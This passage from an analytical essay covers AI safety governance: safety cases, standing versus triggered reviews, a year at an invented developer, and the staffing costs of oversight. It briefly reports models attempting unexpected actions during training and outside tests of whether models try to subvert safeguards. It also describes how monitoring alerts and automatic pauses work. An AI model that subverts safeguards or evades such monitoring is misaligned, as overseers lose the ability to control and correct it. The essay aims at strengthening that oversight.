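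This makes a safety case much harder to ignore than a document in a shared folder. But in Raj's account, a monitoring system stops the job, and nothing suggests that a failed assumption in the safety case would stop it automatically. Someone would still have to notice the failure and act. It is also unclear how much of the new procedure was in force when OpenAI resumed training its most capable models, which The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates to 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the guidelines.

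Outside assessors will test some of the claims. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four that Apollo Research will examine: that training didn't encourage models to subvert OpenAI's safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. A single attempt at any time would disprove the third claim. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, so OpenAI will need its own staff to keep checking that claim afterwards.

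### One year at an invented developer

A hypothetical developer sells a chatbot that small businesses use to draft letters. A standing group of twelve people maintains the company's safety cases. A risk executive, who runs neither research nor products, makes the decisions in the table. The company requires stronger safeguards if a model completes 50 per cent of a set of simulated intrusions.

| Event | Who notices | What it triggers | What the risk executive decides | What the group records |
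|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: first launch | Reviewers measure an intrusion score of 38 per cent | A four-week launch review | Release the model | The score applies only to the tools in the test |
| April: a filter against dangerous requests fails for 40 minutes, without harm | An on-call engineer | An incident review, due in ten days | Require a test before any change to the filter | The case wrongly assumed that the filter always works, so launch tests must include a filter failure |
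| May: second launch | Reviewers find that the model answers too many dangerous requests without the filter | A launch review | Delay release for nine days to improve the model's refusals | The model's refusal rate without the filter |
| June: fewer users check their letters | The standing group, in its monthly survey | A review of effects on users, due in 30 days | Make users confirm names, dates and sums | The share of users who check, which replaces a guess |
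| September: third launch | Reviewers find half as many serious errors in letters | A launch review | Release, with surveys after 30 and 90 days | The new error rate and the survey dates |
| November: fourth launch | Reviewers measure an intrusion score of 52 per cent | A launch review and a demand for stronger safeguards | Release to vetted customers only, though the group advises waiting | The group's objection, the executive's reasons and a date to reconsider |

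In April, the engineer doesn't need the risk executive's permission to take the chatbot offline. The executive decides only what must change afterwards. The failure hurts nobody, but the incident review still produces the test that exposes the weakness in May.

The change in users' behaviour is harder to notice. In January, 60 per cent of users edit a letter before sending it, and the share then falls by two points a month. An alarm triggered by a five-point fall in one month would not go off all year. The standing group instead compares each month with January, and starts a review in June, when the fall reaches ten points.

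Suppose 2 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, and users who edit their letters catch every such error while the others catch none. In January, nobody edits 40 per cent of letters, so 0.8 per cent of all letters go out with a serious error. By June, half go unedited and the figure rises to 1 per cent, though the drafts are no worse. The September model halves the error rate in drafts, so if half the users still edit, the figure falls to 0.5 per cent. But if everyone stops editing because the drafts are better, it returns to 1 per cent, which is why the executive orders more surveys.

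In November the executive overrules the group. She has the authority to accept the risk, so the system hasn't failed. If a vetted customer later misuses the model, the record will show what she knew and why she went ahead. It would be worse if the engineer restarted the filter in April and told nobody, because the May reviewers would then never think to run their most useful test.

### Triggers beyond launches and incidents

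The June review began because of a survey rather than a launch or an accident. The table suggests five other triggers, with invented limits.

| Trigger | Example of a limit | What the standing group checks first |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in test scores | A score rises ten points between monthly runs | Whether the model is now close to a capability threshold |
| New tools | A model gains a tool that its safety case doesn't list | Whether it still fails the old tests when it has the tool |
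| Wider internal access | The number of employees using an unreleased model doubles | Whether monitoring covers the new uses |
| A rival's incident | Another developer or a shared supplier reports a failure | Whether the company's own records contain the same pattern |
| Loss of key staff | The only person who understands a test resigns | Who will take over the test, and what doubts its author never wrote down |

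A trigger based on one score can miss important changes. In late 2026, the leaders of OpenAI proposed that developers prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a common capability limit. They favour basing the limits on a combination of other tests and perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also have missed the May change to the invented model, because new tools don't alter how well a model predicts text.

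Wider internal access needs its own trigger because a review before internal deployment happens only once. Fifty employees might use a model at first and 2,000 a few months later. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* wouldn't necessarily cover this change, because OpenAI applies it to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Losing one person can matter even if the team still exists. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left in 2026 within weeks of two other leaders of safety-related work. Such departures may have nothing to do with safety, but a developer should still reassign the person's tests and unanswered questions before their last day, while they can explain them.

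More triggers also mean more interruptions. If each of the five fires once every ten weeks, the company will have 26 interruptions a year. Most should take less than a day to resolve. The standing group checks whether the event affects any assumption in a safety case and, if it doesn't, records the event and takes no further action.

### Signs that the combination is failing

Findings without a named owner are an early sign of trouble, because if the record says that "engineering" will repair a filter, no specific person has to do it. The group could publish within the company how many findings have been open for more than 60 days and who is responsible for each.

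Another sign is that managers cancel the group's meetings in the weeks before a launch. That is when reviewers most need to hear that a test has stopped working, even though everyone is busy. A manager can check whether the group is active only when nothing urgent is happening by comparing attendance before launches with attendance during the rest of the year.

When triggers stop firing, the company may have become safer, or people may have stopped reporting. Suppose triggers used to fire six times a year, at random moments, and have not fired for six months. If nothing had changed, the chance of a gap that long would be only about 5 per cent. To check whether people are still reporting, someone could connect a harmless new tool to a test model and see whether anybody asks about it.

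A developer can also replay old incidents, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in, but a replay shows only that the alert works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September's incident a person began looking at the alert three minutes after it arrived, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

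A subtler sign that reviews have become a formality is that the safety case barely changes. After four launches, it should contain new tests, corrected assumptions or at least a few answered questions, not only a new model name and date.

### Who is responsible, and is it worth the cost?

The main objection to two systems is that each may leave a problem to the other. The standing group can say that it only gives advice, and whoever decides can say that the group never objected. Tom's Guide asks who inside OpenAI has the power to say that a model has gone too far, and a second system could make that question harder to answer.

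The best remedy is to make one person responsible for each decision and to agree in advance what happens if that person does nothing. The standing group is responsible for the accuracy of the record, and the decision-maker is responsible for the risk. If the decision-maker misses the deadline, the model loses the tool or the run stops. Confusion about who is in charge then delays the people who want to proceed, so they have a strong reason to find out. OpenAI's automatic pause for alerts that nobody acknowledges works this way.

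Several people can have the power to stop a run without much confusion, because a single veto is enough. Restarting it is harder, since each person may assume that someone else has checked the repair. The developer should therefore name one person who can approve a restart, and an internal auditor can check whether that person makes the decision in practice.

The staff time required is a stronger objection. After nine launches a year, the ten reviewers from the earlier example have 120 person-weeks left for everything else. If 26 alarms take a day each, they use about five person-weeks. Six full reviews at eight person-weeks each take another 48, and one person who keeps the safety cases up to date takes 48 more. That leaves only 19 person-weeks to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, and that search is much of the reason for having a standing group.

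An up-to-date record could save reviewers some of that time. If it shortened each launch review from 40 person-weeks to 34, they would gain 54 person-weeks and have 73 left. No developer appears to have published a figure for this saving, so a company that combines standing and triggered review should measure how long its reviews take before and after the change.

Pauses also disrupt work, including safety research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August a significant number of OpenAI's research jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work, which was sensible because people trying to make a model safer may need to run it. A developer that plans for pauses should therefore maintain secure systems where that work can continue.
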